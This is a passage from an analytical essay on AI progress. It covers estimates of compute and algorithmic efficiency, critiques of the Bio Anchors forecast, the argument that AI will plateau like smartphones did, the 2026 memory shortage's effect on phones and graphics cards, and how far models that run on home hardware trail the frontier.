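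Price-performance would matter more if budgets stopped growing. If spending and the length of training runs stayed constant, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3.0), and price-performance would account for over a quarter of the logarithmic growth.

Newer data change the proportions only slightly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. With the same algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and price-performance accounts for about a seventh of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

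The price of using AI has also fallen much faster than the price of chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, which they attribute to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. If hardware contributed 49% a year, it explains between a sixth and a quarter of the fall.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

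Algorithmic progress is the largest and least certain component of the growth estimate. The figure of 3.0-fold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports that with updated data, the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

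Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from improvement that extra compute or data doesn't explain. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can go wrong. In a simplified version of his model, a language model's loss L, which measures its errors in predicting text, depends on the amount of training data D:

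L = B × (qD)^(−β)

Here B is a constant, β measures how much extra data helps, and q is the quality of the methods. If q grows as e^(gt), the logarithm of the loss falls by βg each year when the amount of data stays the same. Dividing an estimate of that yearly fall by β gives g. If the fall is 0.04, a β of 0.04 gives g = 1, which means methods improve 2.7-fold a year, while a β of 0.37 means they improve by only 11% a year.

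Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the study behind the threefold figure estimated about 0.04. Companies choose how much data to use, and one with better methods might need less of it to produce a leading model. Its models would then do surprisingly well with little data, which would make data seem hardly to matter in the statistical fit. The opposite bias can occur if the companies with the best methods also use the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 93% or as 16.5%.

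The ratio between the two values suggests that the estimated growth rate could be nine times too high, in which case growth would be 13% a year rather than threefold. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument, and the original study attributed its low β to the sizes of the models in its data. If Whitfill were right, effective compute would be growing about fourfold a year, and cheaper chips would account for over a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

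Other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted lines through the models that reached given capability levels with the least training compute. It found that the compute needed had fallen 16- to 60-fold a year since 2023. A commenter on the article argued that the highest figure depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. At capability levels that did not involve these models, the compute needed still fell 16- to 26-fold a year.

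Trend lines based on only a few models can give absurd results. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement repeated every month for a year, the total gain in efficiency would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

Matching the best existing model is also easier than surpassing it. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, but it could only be made once BERT had been trained. A rate that includes such savings is useful for predicting how soon competitors will match today's best model, but too high for predicting how soon a better one will appear.

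*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models for this reason. It still found gains of four- to fivefold a year, depending on which model family was used as the reference, with intervals ranging from no progress to tenfold. Ho's own best guess, which includes progress in later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

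### Algorithms that need more compute

Some algorithms show their full value only in large models, although the growth account treats compute and algorithms as separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. According to Ho's summary, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A researcher who never used more than 10^15 FLOP would have missed most of the benefit.

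Extrapolating the experiments to the largest models implies a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that five other well-known improvements, including a better way of encoding word positions, together increased efficiency less than 1.5-fold.

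Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore result from higher spending. Suppose, for illustration, that 88% of the threefold yearly gain depends on growing compute and shrinks in proportion to the logarithmic growth in compute. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year, instead of the 4.5-fold expected if algorithmic progress were independent of compute. If only price-performance were flat, growth would be 5.4-fold instead of about sevenfold. Cheaper chips would therefore matter more than their one-sixth share suggests, and spending would also matter more.

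The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to models trained with 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. They also did not test better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. He points out that AI capabilities improved over the year before his article even though training compute barely grew, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that depend on scale.

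Researchers also need compute to discover new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. Since a dollar buys only 49% more compute each year, the cost of developing such methods would rise by about a third annually. But Barnett also found that half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, so limited compute would slow the search for better methods but not stop it.

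### Effective compute is not capability

Alexander writes that 10.7-fold growth in effective compute lets a company train an AI "10.7x better" than the year before. This mistakes an input for a result, because the growth only lets the company train a model as if it had 10.7 times as much compute.

Training compute and AI capability can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

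A forecaster can always explain such a case by saying that algorithms improved. But analysts estimate algorithmic efficiency from the capabilities of finished models, so effective compute would describe the improvement without predicting it. To predict improvements, a forecaster must assume that the past relation between effective compute and capability will continue.

That relation may have changed in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. On three of four measures, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a one-off jump in performance as well as the faster trend. Within a few months, developers had made several changes, including using more trial-and-error training and more compute for each answer. Training compute doesn't include the compute used for answers, so Cotra's formula would have missed that part of the change even with perfect data.

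### Critics of the whole method

Some critics think Bio Anchors would have been flawed even with better numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argued against using the brain to estimate how much compute an AI needs. He also expected unpredictable new approaches to matter more than gradual algorithmic progress. He concluded that AI would probably come earlier than Cotra predicted, according to *Bio Anchors*, a collection of Alexander's writing on the report.

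Alexander replies that no such new approach has appeared and that progress has been smooth and measurable. He regards the change of pace in 2024 as too small to count. Other readers disagree, because reasoning models changed the relation between compute and performance that the forecast relies on. Alexander does accept Yudkowsky's argument about timing. If existing methods would have taken until the 2050s, people would have had decades to find better ones, so AI was likely to arrive sooner either way.

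The evolution anchor was the strangest. It was based on the total computation done by all animals' nervous systems, nearly all of which came from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Critics took this as a sign that the method had become irrelevant to the question. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast date. This is a better defense of the average than of the method, since a middle estimate can be as unfounded as the extreme ones.

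The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Computing prices turned out not to be the main problem, but Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she used single values instead of ranges for the rates of change in prices and algorithms.

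If compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 14 years at the low end of Ho's range for algorithmic progress (twofold a year) and just over five years at the high end (50-fold a year). The faster rate would have met the requirement in 2025, so either algorithms did not improve that fast throughout the period, or transformative AI needs more compute than Cotra's anchors suggested.

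## The argument that AI will level off as smartphones did

People who expect AI to stop improving often reason from the phone in their pocket. The columnist John Naughton (2024), in *My new iPhone symbolises stagnation, not innovation*, began with his own purchase. He had replaced a five-year-old iPhone 11 with a very expensive iPhone 15, and the rest of his headline predicts that "a similar fate awaits AI". The argument has three premises:

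- Smartphones improved quickly for years and then flattened.
- Technologies follow S-curves, so rapid progress eventually slows.
- AI already shows signs of maturity, namely cheaper small models, high energy costs and weak adoption.

The conclusion that AI will soon level off also depends on the unstated premise that AI faces the same limits that slowed phones.

In 2017 the technology analyst Benedict Evans described the phone's S-curve in more detail in *The end of smartphone innovation*. He wrote that progress is slow at first because people are still working out the basic concepts, and slows again once they have solved the big problems. He thought the curve for personal computers had been flat for years and the curve for smartphones was starting to flatten.

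Evans's curve shows "perceptible improvement", not technical progress, and he still expected cameras and graphics chips to improve substantially. He also saw the slowdown as a sign of Apple's and Google's strength, because no newcomer could overturn them until another S-curve began. He thought phones were nearing the end of their curve and named AI as the technology industry's new one, although he expected glasses that display virtual objects to be the next big change in the devices people carry.

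### Three ways for a phone to flatten

A product can level off because it reaches a technical limit, its market is saturated, or its users no longer notice the improvements. Phones have leveled off for all three reasons, but in different respects.

Naughton's new phone had an A17 Pro chip and a terabyte of storage, so it was an iPhone 15 Pro. The table compares it with an iPhone 11, using Apple's specifications for everything except battery capacity, which comes from people who took the phones apart.

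| Metric | iPhone 11 (2019) | iPhone 15 Pro (2023) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the processor | 8.5 billion | 19 billion | 2.2 |
| Main camera | 12 megapixels | 48 megapixels | 4 |
| Largest storage option | 256 GB | 1 terabyte | 4 |
| Battery capacity | 3,110 mAh | 3,274 mAh | 1.05 |
| Video playback on one charge | 17 hours | 23 hours | 1.35 |

The comparison somewhat overstates progress, because Naughton also moved up from Apple's standard range to its Pro range, and four times as many pixels don't make a photograph four times as good. But the processor had clearly not reached a ceiling, since its transistor count grew by 22% a year, doubling every three and a half years.

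The battery came closest to a technical limit. The amount of energy that battery cells can store grows slowly, and a larger battery makes a phone thicker or heavier. Space is so tight that Apple fitted all the computing parts of the thin iPhone Air into the bump around its camera, a solution that Stratechery's *iPhones 17 and the Sugar Water Trap* praises as a marvel of engineering. Even so, video playback time rose by 35% with only 5% more battery capacity, presumably because the other parts used less power.

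Processors are a good example of improvement that users stop noticing. If an app takes four seconds to open, a chip that is twice as fast saves two seconds. After five doublings the app opens in an eighth of a second, and the next doubling saves only a sixteenth of a second. Each doubling improves the chip by the same factor but saves the user half as much time as the one before.

Buchmann (2024), in *Has the iPhone's progress slowed down?*, quotes user comments such as "The only new thing is the colour". The reviewer in Air Mail's *The iPhone Air* (2025) suggests that the phone might be the best ever but admits that new iPhones stopped being exciting in 2023. People with more demanding uses still notice some changes. Naughton, for example, found his new camera significantly better, which mattered to him because he publishes photographs in his newsletter.

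Sales figures show that the smartphone market is saturated. The research firm IDC counted about 1.47 billion smartphones shipped in 2016. By 2025 the number had fallen to 1.27 billion (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). In 2017 Evans expected the number of people with a smartphone to double to five billion within a few years. If about five billion people now have one, sales of 1.27 billion a year imply that people replace their phones about every four years (5 / 1.27).

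A market can shrink in this way because its products are good enough to last. A device with a saturated market can also support businesses that keep growing. Evans observes in *Apple innovation and execution* that sales of the Apple Watch and AirPods seem to have stabilised, while Apple's services, which depend on people owning its devices, reached 100 billion dollars in 2024.

Only a technical limit would be a reason to expect AI's capabilities to stop improving. A saturated market limits sales, and technology can keep improving without users noticing. The clearest technical limit on phones was the battery, which AI in a data centre doesn't use. Phone processors, which are much more like AI hardware, kept improving.

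### AI's signs of maturity

In July 2024, AI progress seemed to have slowed. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in March 2023, and almost a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus set a new record of just 126.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130 in June 2024, for a total gain of less than four points in 15 months. Someone who extrapolated from that trend would have expected little progress over the next few years.

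OpenAI released the first reasoning models less than seven weeks after Naughton's column. Epoch AI fitted a trend of 14 points a year to 13 record-setting models since then, and a trend of 6 points a year to ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Extending the slower trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, which the slower trend would take almost three more years to reach.

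No model had beaten that score by 1 September 2026, when Epoch AI collected its data, although the trend line had reached about 165 by then. This pause is weak evidence of a plateau because it had lasted 84 days, and two earlier gaps between records since September 2024 had lasted 96 and 104 days. METR's finding in November that recent models could finish tasks that take a human a working week is also evidence against a plateau.

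Cheaper small models are not a sign that AI has matured, because large models have kept improving and small models have improved about as quickly. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in the same month as Naughton's column, scored 126.9 on the ECI. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 149.3 in March 2026, a gain of 13.5 points a year. It was 19 points ahead of the best model available when Naughton wrote. Falling prices are a poor sign of maturity anyway, since chips got cheaper during the decades when they improved fastest.

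High energy use doesn't show that a technology is mature either, because total energy use rises whenever companies run more chips. Electricity can also cost much less than the chip it powers. Suppose an AI chip costs 30,000 dollars, lasts five years and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 980 dollars a year, compared with 6,000 dollars a year for the chip. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 14%.

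Difficulty getting enough power to a site can delay AI projects even when companies have the money and the chips. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that some data centre operators have secured chips before they have the power or infrastructure to use them. However, buying chips this early suggests that these operators expected demand to keep growing.

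Weak adoption of AI is evidence against the argument, because smartphones leveled off after billions of people had bought one. A technology that few people use is more like the smartphone in 2007 than in 2017. Evans points out that touchscreen phones also started slowly. There was an influential demonstration in 2006 and the iPhone went on sale in 2007, but sales rose sharply only from 2010.

Customers are also spending much more on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew nearly 16-fold between the end of 2024 and July 2026. It is hard to call a market growing this fast saturated, though revenue is an imperfect measure of use. A few large customers can account for much of it, and it doesn't show how much customers benefit.

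AI also lacks a settled winner, a sign of maturity that Evans saw in phones. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, but Google set two and Anthropic set the latest.

### A pocket and a data centre

The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that AI hardware faces the same limits as a phone. A phone has to fit in a pocket, stay cool enough to hold, run all day on one battery and cost no more than a household will pay. Without a fan, it can sustain only a few watts of heat output. A rack of 72 Nvidia AI chips gives off more than 100 kilowatts, and its owner can cool it with liquid and install another rack next to it.

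AI training budgets can also grow much faster than smartphone prices. IDC's forecasts imply that the average smartphone cost about 585 dollars in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading language models has grown 3.5-fold a year. If phone prices rose at that rate, the average phone would cost about 307,000 dollars after five years. AI developers can increase their spending so quickly because millions of customers can share the cost of one model, and because investors provide money before the model has customers.

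But spending on AI can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long either. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost 525 billion in five years. Few companies could pay that unless AI had become far more profitable. Progress could continue after spending levelled off, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would still increase effective compute.

Memory chips may become a limit sooner. IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of available memory production through long-term agreements and orders. If they bought all the rest, their supply would only double. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year, which means it doubles about every six months. Further growth would have to come from new factories or from chips and software that make better use of each gigabyte.

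The limits on memory and power are real, but companies can raise them with enough time and money by building memory factories, power stations and power lines. Phone makers can't raise the limit on a phone's size in the same way, because phones have to fit in a pocket.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The argument takes slow progress in phones as a sign that AI will level off too. In 2026, demand for AI itself made phones and PCs more expensive and reduced their sales.

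Phones, PCs and data centres all need DRAM chips and NAND flash, which stores files when the power is off. Memory makers can earn more by selling to AI companies, which leaves less for consumer products. In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose by 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND, according to TechSpot. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that by October, memory cost phone makers about 350% more than a year earlier. Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, stopped selling memory directly to consumers, which Outlook Respawn (2026) describes as a further strain on gaming hardware.

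The table shows IDC's forecasts from December 2026. The average prices for 2025 and 2026 and the number of PCs for 2025 are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The PC figure for 2027 would be the lowest since 2005. IDC also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% that year.

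Cheap phones account for the whole expected fall in smartphone shipments. IDC expects shipments of phones under 200 dollars to fall by about 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, while total shipments fall by 314 million. Shipments of more expensive phones would rise by about 39 million, though partly because price increases push some cheap models above 200 dollars. Selling fewer cheap phones also raises the average price, in addition to the 10% to 30% increases IDC expects from every major brand in 2027.

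The decline was sharpest in the third quarter of 2026, when IDC counted 22% fewer phones than a year earlier. Counterpoint Research found a 20% fall and the weakest third quarter since 2012, according to *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026). *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reported that shipments of phone processors were also on course to fall by nearly 20% over the year.

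Even forecasts of smartphone shipments for the current year changed a lot. In July 2026, handset makers told Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*, that shipments might fall by only a single-digit percentage that year. A month later, IDC's Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) forecast a 16.7% fall in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. By December, IDC expected a 14% fall for 2026, but it had also cut its August forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones.

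None of the three kinds of flattening explains why sales fell so suddenly. Francisco Jeronimo of IDC says people are keeping their phones longer because retail prices have risen. If five billion people own a smartphone, sales of 953 million a year would mean that they replace it about every five years instead of every four. The main cause of this longer replacement cycle was the price of memory, but someone who saw only the cycle might conclude that phones had stopped improving.

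### Gaming graphics cards

The shortage is especially visible in gaming graphics cards because Nvidia makes both these cards and the leading AI chips. Nvidia appears not to have launched a new gaming chip in 2026, for the first time in about three decades.

Ma and Liu's *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage* reported early in the year that Nvidia planned to release no new gaming GPU in 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge of the plan. TrendForce's summary of the report, *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026), adds that Nvidia was giving AI accelerators priority for its limited memory. The company was also cutting production of its existing RTX 50 cards, which date from January 2025. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* notes that Nvidia had not officially confirmed any decision to skip 2026.

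Later news was consistent with the report. In July, *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) described an improved set of cards that Nvidia was holding back because of memory prices. The cards need 3 GB memory chips, which reportedly cost two to three times as much as the 2 GB chips in the existing cards, or 33% to 100% more per gigabyte. *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5050 9GB May Be Dead* (Lilly, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners had heard nothing more about a rumoured entry-level card with extra memory.

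Existing cards also became more expensive. In late July, the price of one RTX 5060 card in China rose overnight by $75 to $475, or 19% (Khan, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX 5060 Spikes $75 Overnight In China*). Nvidia's *GeForce at Gamescom 2026* (2026) promoted game demonstrations and prizes of RTX 50 cards for a large games fair in August. TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) relays claims by several leakers that the next generation won't arrive until 2028. Such rumours are unreliable, but that date would end a decade in which Nvidia released a new generation about every two years.

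Nvidia's gaming cards improved very little in 2026, while the company was preparing Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI hardware. The cards stalled partly because AI chips were selling so well, so they were a misleading measure of Nvidia's overall progress.

Memory makers plan to expand production in 2028, and IDC expects some relief in the second half of that year. IDC forecasts that PC shipments will then grow by 4.0% and phone shipments by 3.1%, far too little to reverse the losses. AI and server customers are likely to get much of the new memory first. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools.

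### A limit without a date or a level

Naughton is right that AI progress must eventually hit limits. Training budgets can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year, and new factories and power stations take time to build. But the comparison with phones doesn't show when AI progress will level off or how capable AI will be by then, and no one can tell an S-curve's ceiling from its early data.

If AI followed the smartphone's timetable, the date at which it leveled off would depend on which AI system one treats as the equivalent of the first iPhone, and the history of phones gives no basis for choosing one. Ten years passed between the first iPhone in 2007 and Evans's remark that smartphones were starting to flatten. Ten years from AlexNet, the image-recognition model of 2012, gives 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Starting from GPT-3 gives 2030, and starting from ChatGPT gives 2032. PCs would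 give a longer timetable, since people had been buying them for decades before Evans called their curve flat.

Where phones leveled off depended on what people wanted from a pocket device. Once messages, maps and photographs worked well, a faster processor made little difference to most users. AI may reach a similar point for some purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes might see no difference between this year's model and last year's. But if the newer model can do a week of programming that the older one could not, a company that needs software written would notice at once.

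## Where consumer hardware does tell us about AI

A trend in consumer hardware can predict an AI capability when that hardware directly limits it. In 2012 this was true of AlexNet, then the best image-recognition system in the world. Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained it on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. They wrote that the size of the network was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and they expected better results from faster cards.

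### Four conditions

A projection from a hardware trend to an AI capability is sound if:

- the component is part of what produces the capability;
- the component is the bottleneck, so that improving it improves the whole;
- developers have no substitute for it, such as a better algorithm or more of the same part;
- the trend's metric is the one that matters for the capability.

AlexNet met most of these conditions. Gaming cards did the training, their memory capped the size of the network, and gigabytes per card was a sensible metric. But Krizhevsky's team had already split the network across two cards as a substitute for a larger one. Developers later split models across thousands of chips, and the memory of a single gaming card stopped limiting the best models.

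Whether the conditions hold also depends on the prediction. For example, a graphics card can determine how fast a model answers without determining how good the answers are.

### What fits on a gaming card or a phone

People can run open-weight models on their own computers. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and one with a trillion takes up 500 GB. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. The trillion-parameter model would need 16 of these cards for its parameters alone.

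A single card also needs memory for things other than the model's parameters. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Somala and Emberson, Epoch AI, 2025) allows about 7 GB for the data a model stores while processing an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for other software. The remaining memory on an RTX 5090 can hold about 40 billion parameters. The previous card, the RTX 4090, had 24 GB and could hold about 28 billion.

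Longer answers reduce the size of the model that fits in memory. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens, and the data they store along the way takes up about 16 GB. On Somala and Emberson's assumptions, that leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write. If it reads all its parameters for every token, then

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

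The RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, a 2024 chip for expensive phones, supports memory that makes 10.6 billion transfers per second. With a 64-bit connection, which carries 8 bytes per transfer, the phone can read about 85 GB per second. The table assumes 4 bits per parameter and a phone with 12 GB of memory.

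| Parameters | Size | Gaming card, tokens per second | Phone, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 GB | at most 896 | at most 42 |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | at most 448 | at most 21 |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | at most 112 | does not fit |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | does not fit | does not fit |

Real speeds are lower, partly because the model also has to read its notes. With 7 GB of notes, the limit for the 32-billion-parameter model falls from 112 to 78 tokens per second. The phone's 21 tokens per second is still faster than most people read, but at that speed a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering would make the user wait about 16 minutes.

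Many newer models read only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits. By the same formula, the phone's memory is fast enough to produce 57 tokens per second, but it is too small to hold the whole model, which takes up 17.5 GB.

Small models can do useful work on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a network connection.

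### Six to twelve months behind the frontier

Somala and Emberson also measured how far the best models that fit on one gaming card trailed the best models overall. They plotted each group's top scores against release dates, fitted a line to each group, and calculated the average time between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
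| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' choices between two answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74%. The four measures are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes the two tests below it in the table.

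The gap was larger in user ratings than in test scores. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an LM Arena rating of 1,461, compared with 1,382 for the best model that fitted on a gaming graphics card. Under the rating formula, users would prefer the smaller model's answer about 39% of the time. The small models' ratings were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of open-weight models of all sizes, supports this concern. These models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The private figure may be somewhat too high because OpenAI had access to most of the problems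 in one private benchmark, and the outside companies that host open models for testing sometimes run them badly.

If public tests overstate the ability of small models to the same degree, a measured lag of seven months on GPQA Diamond would mean an actual lag of about a year. That is close to the lag on LM Arena, though the match could be a coincidence.

### Better models on the same card

Epoch AI gives three reasons why models that run on home computers have stayed so close to the frontier. Developers of open-weight models have scaled them up about as fast as their closed competitors, distillation has worked well, and graphics cards have improved. Its data suggest that better graphics cards contributed least.

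The move from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised the limit on model size once, from 28 to 40 billion parameters. Meanwhile, models of a given size kept improving. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version trained on the outputs of its much larger model R1, which scored 62% with the same number of parameters. In April 2025, Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored 69% with less than half as many parameters, so it would have run on the older card too.

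This continued in 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, points out that the model scored only one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 13.5 GB, while the 1.7-trillion-parameter model takes up 850 GB.

Memory therefore limits the size of a home model, but better training substitutes for size. Someone who projected home AI from the memory of gaming cards would have expected almost no progress after the RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, because Nvidia has not released a better gaming card since.

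The substitute works less well for factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares Qwen3.5 27B with GPT-5 at medium effort. Their overall scores were equal, and the small model led on agent tasks by 55 to 46. But on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises wrong answers, it scored −42, compared with −10 for GPT-5 and −30 for a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models cannot close this gap by reasoning for longer alone. For a home user who needs a model to know obscure facts without looking them up, the card's memory is still a good guide to what is possible.

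### The lag and the price of a card in 2026

*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research up to October 2026, includes no update of the gaming-card study, but other scores give a rough idea of the current lag. Qwen3.5 27B scored 86% on GPQA Diamond in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 scored 85%.

In late 2026, the best small open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* scored 300 on the company's Progress Index, which, like the ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 on the same index 177 days before 3 December, so home models trailed the frontier by about six months or more. The best open model of any size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind the frontier.

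Two of the top small models scored almost the same but put very different workloads on the card. Qwen4 35B A3B scored 300 while using 3 billion parameters per token. Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 299 but apparently uses all 33 billion of its parameters, so the card has to read 11 times as much data for each token.

While home models improved, the card became much more expensive. The RTX 5090 launched at 1,999 dollars, and the 2025 study described it as costing under 2,500. By September 2026 it was selling for around 5,000, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). In mid-November the cheapest one at a large American retailer cost 6,599 dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A dollar then bought 70% less performance than at launch. Prices of other cards rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control*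 (2026) found an increase of 35% in three months.

The card became more expensive while the models it could run improved. A projection from price-performance would have predicted worse home AI each month. But price does affect how many people can use these models. At 6,599 dollars, far fewer households can afford a card that runs models as good as last year's frontier than could at 1,999. A MacBook is another substitute, since it can also run a compressed model of about 30 billion parameters, though usually more slowly.

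### A lag measures spread, not speed

The lag helps predict what people will soon be able to run at home. If it stays between six and 12 months, today's best models are a better guide to what a gaming card will do next year than plans for the next card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new frontier capability will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, which makes it harder to regulate.

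But the lag doesn't measure how fast the frontier moves. With a constant nine-month lag, home models would trail the frontier by 10.5 ECI points if it gained 14 points a year, but by only 4.5 if it gained 6.

The same is true of time horizons. If open models trail by L months and the frontier's horizon doubles every T months, the frontier's horizon is 2^(L/T) times as long as theirs. Mozilla estimates that open models of any size trail by 4.4 months and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which makes the frontier's horizon 1.74 times as long. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as reported after METR's November update, the same lag makes it 2.3 times as long.

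A slowdown at the frontier would also take time to show up in models that run on home computers, because small models could keep improving for months as they caught up with larger ones. Someone who judged AI by the progress of models on their own computer might therefore notice a plateau, or a sudden acceleration, up to a year late.

### Robots and smart glasses

The slow growth of battery energy limits AI most clearly when the AI has to move around. A humanoid robot's running time equals the energy in its battery divided by the power it draws. In 2022 Tesla presented a prototype of its Optimus robot with a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery. By Tesla's figures, it drew about 100 watts sitting down and 500 watts walking briskly, so a full charge would have lasted about 23 hours of sitting or 4.6 hours of walking. In 2025 the American company Figure introduced Figure 03, which also has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour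 battery. The company says it runs for five hours, which implies an average of 460 watts. These figures come from the makers, not from independent tests.

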